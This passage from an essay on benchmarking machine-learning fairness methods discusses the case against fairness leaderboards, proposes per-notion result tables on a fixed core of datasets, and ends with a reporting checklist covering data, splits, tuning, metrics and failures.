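Numbering each version of the core and publishing its known faults would help. So would running at least one alternative for each disputed choice, or a random sample of pipelines, as in the studies of data preparation. These extra runs can show whether a method's lead depends on a default, but not which default is right. For example, if merging racial groups changes which method ranks first, someone still has to decide which groups matter.

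### The case against leaderboards

A shared core could easily become a leaderboard, which ranks systems by a single score. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, argue that researchers should abandon fairness leaderboards but keep benchmarks. In their example, some blind users want software that describes photographs to mention a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. A score that averages how accurately the software guesses gender with how often it avoids guessing would hide this conflict.

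They add that optimising for a metric can make it less meaningful. For example, a model can close a gap between groups by treating most of them worse. They would instead measure progress by whether new methods let people control trade-offs they couldn't control before. Citing this work, Defrance and colleagues conclude in *BiMi Sheets* that no general leaderboard for fairness methods can exist.

This argument is convincing against an overall score, because no one can calculate how many points of equal opportunity are worth one point of demographic parity for every bank and hospital. It is much weaker against a table that compares methods on one dataset, by one formula and under one fairness limit. Wang and colleagues themselves accept specialised leaderboards for well-understood applications, if the creators state which values the rankings prioritise.

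Benchmarks should report results on the fixed core in a separate table for each fairness notion, without naming an overall winner. These tables can show that one method kept more accuracy than another under stated conditions, but not that a hospital should use that method or that the notion suits the hospital's patients. Researchers may start designing methods to do well on the core datasets. Regularly adding new datasets, after researchers have fixed their methods' settings, would make it harder to tailor methods to the benchmark.

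### A reporting checklist

General checklists for benchmarks already exist. Digital Government Hub's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* summarises BetterBench, which assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 best practices and proposed a minimum checklist. The list below covers what readers need to compare fairness methods across suites.

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Data | source, year and place; rows and columns; cleaning code and checksum |
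| Outcome | how it was made binary, and which value is positive |
| Groups | definition of each group, its size in the test set and its number of positive outcomes |
| Splits | row numbers for training, validation and testing in every run |
| Method | package and version; whether it needs the sensitive attribute at decision time |
| Base model | type, training settings, and whether its inputs include the sensitive attribute |
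| Tuning | range of settings, number of tries, computing time, and the data and rule for choosing |
| Metrics | formula and sign; scores or decisions; each group's rates |
| Baseline | results without a fairness method, with the same tuning budget and splits |
| Trade-offs | every operating point, including poor ones |
| Failures | runs attempted, completed, crashed, timed out and excluded; time limit and hardware |
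| Spread | standard deviation or standard error, number of runs and number of independent datasets |
| Predictions | score and decision for every validation and test record |
| Reference runs | results for the shared baseline and methods, with versions |
| Variations | every departure from the core, with a baseline that has the same change |
| Gaps in coverage | groups, fairness notions and types of data that nobody tested |
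| Copied results | original source, any conversion, and known differences from the other rows |
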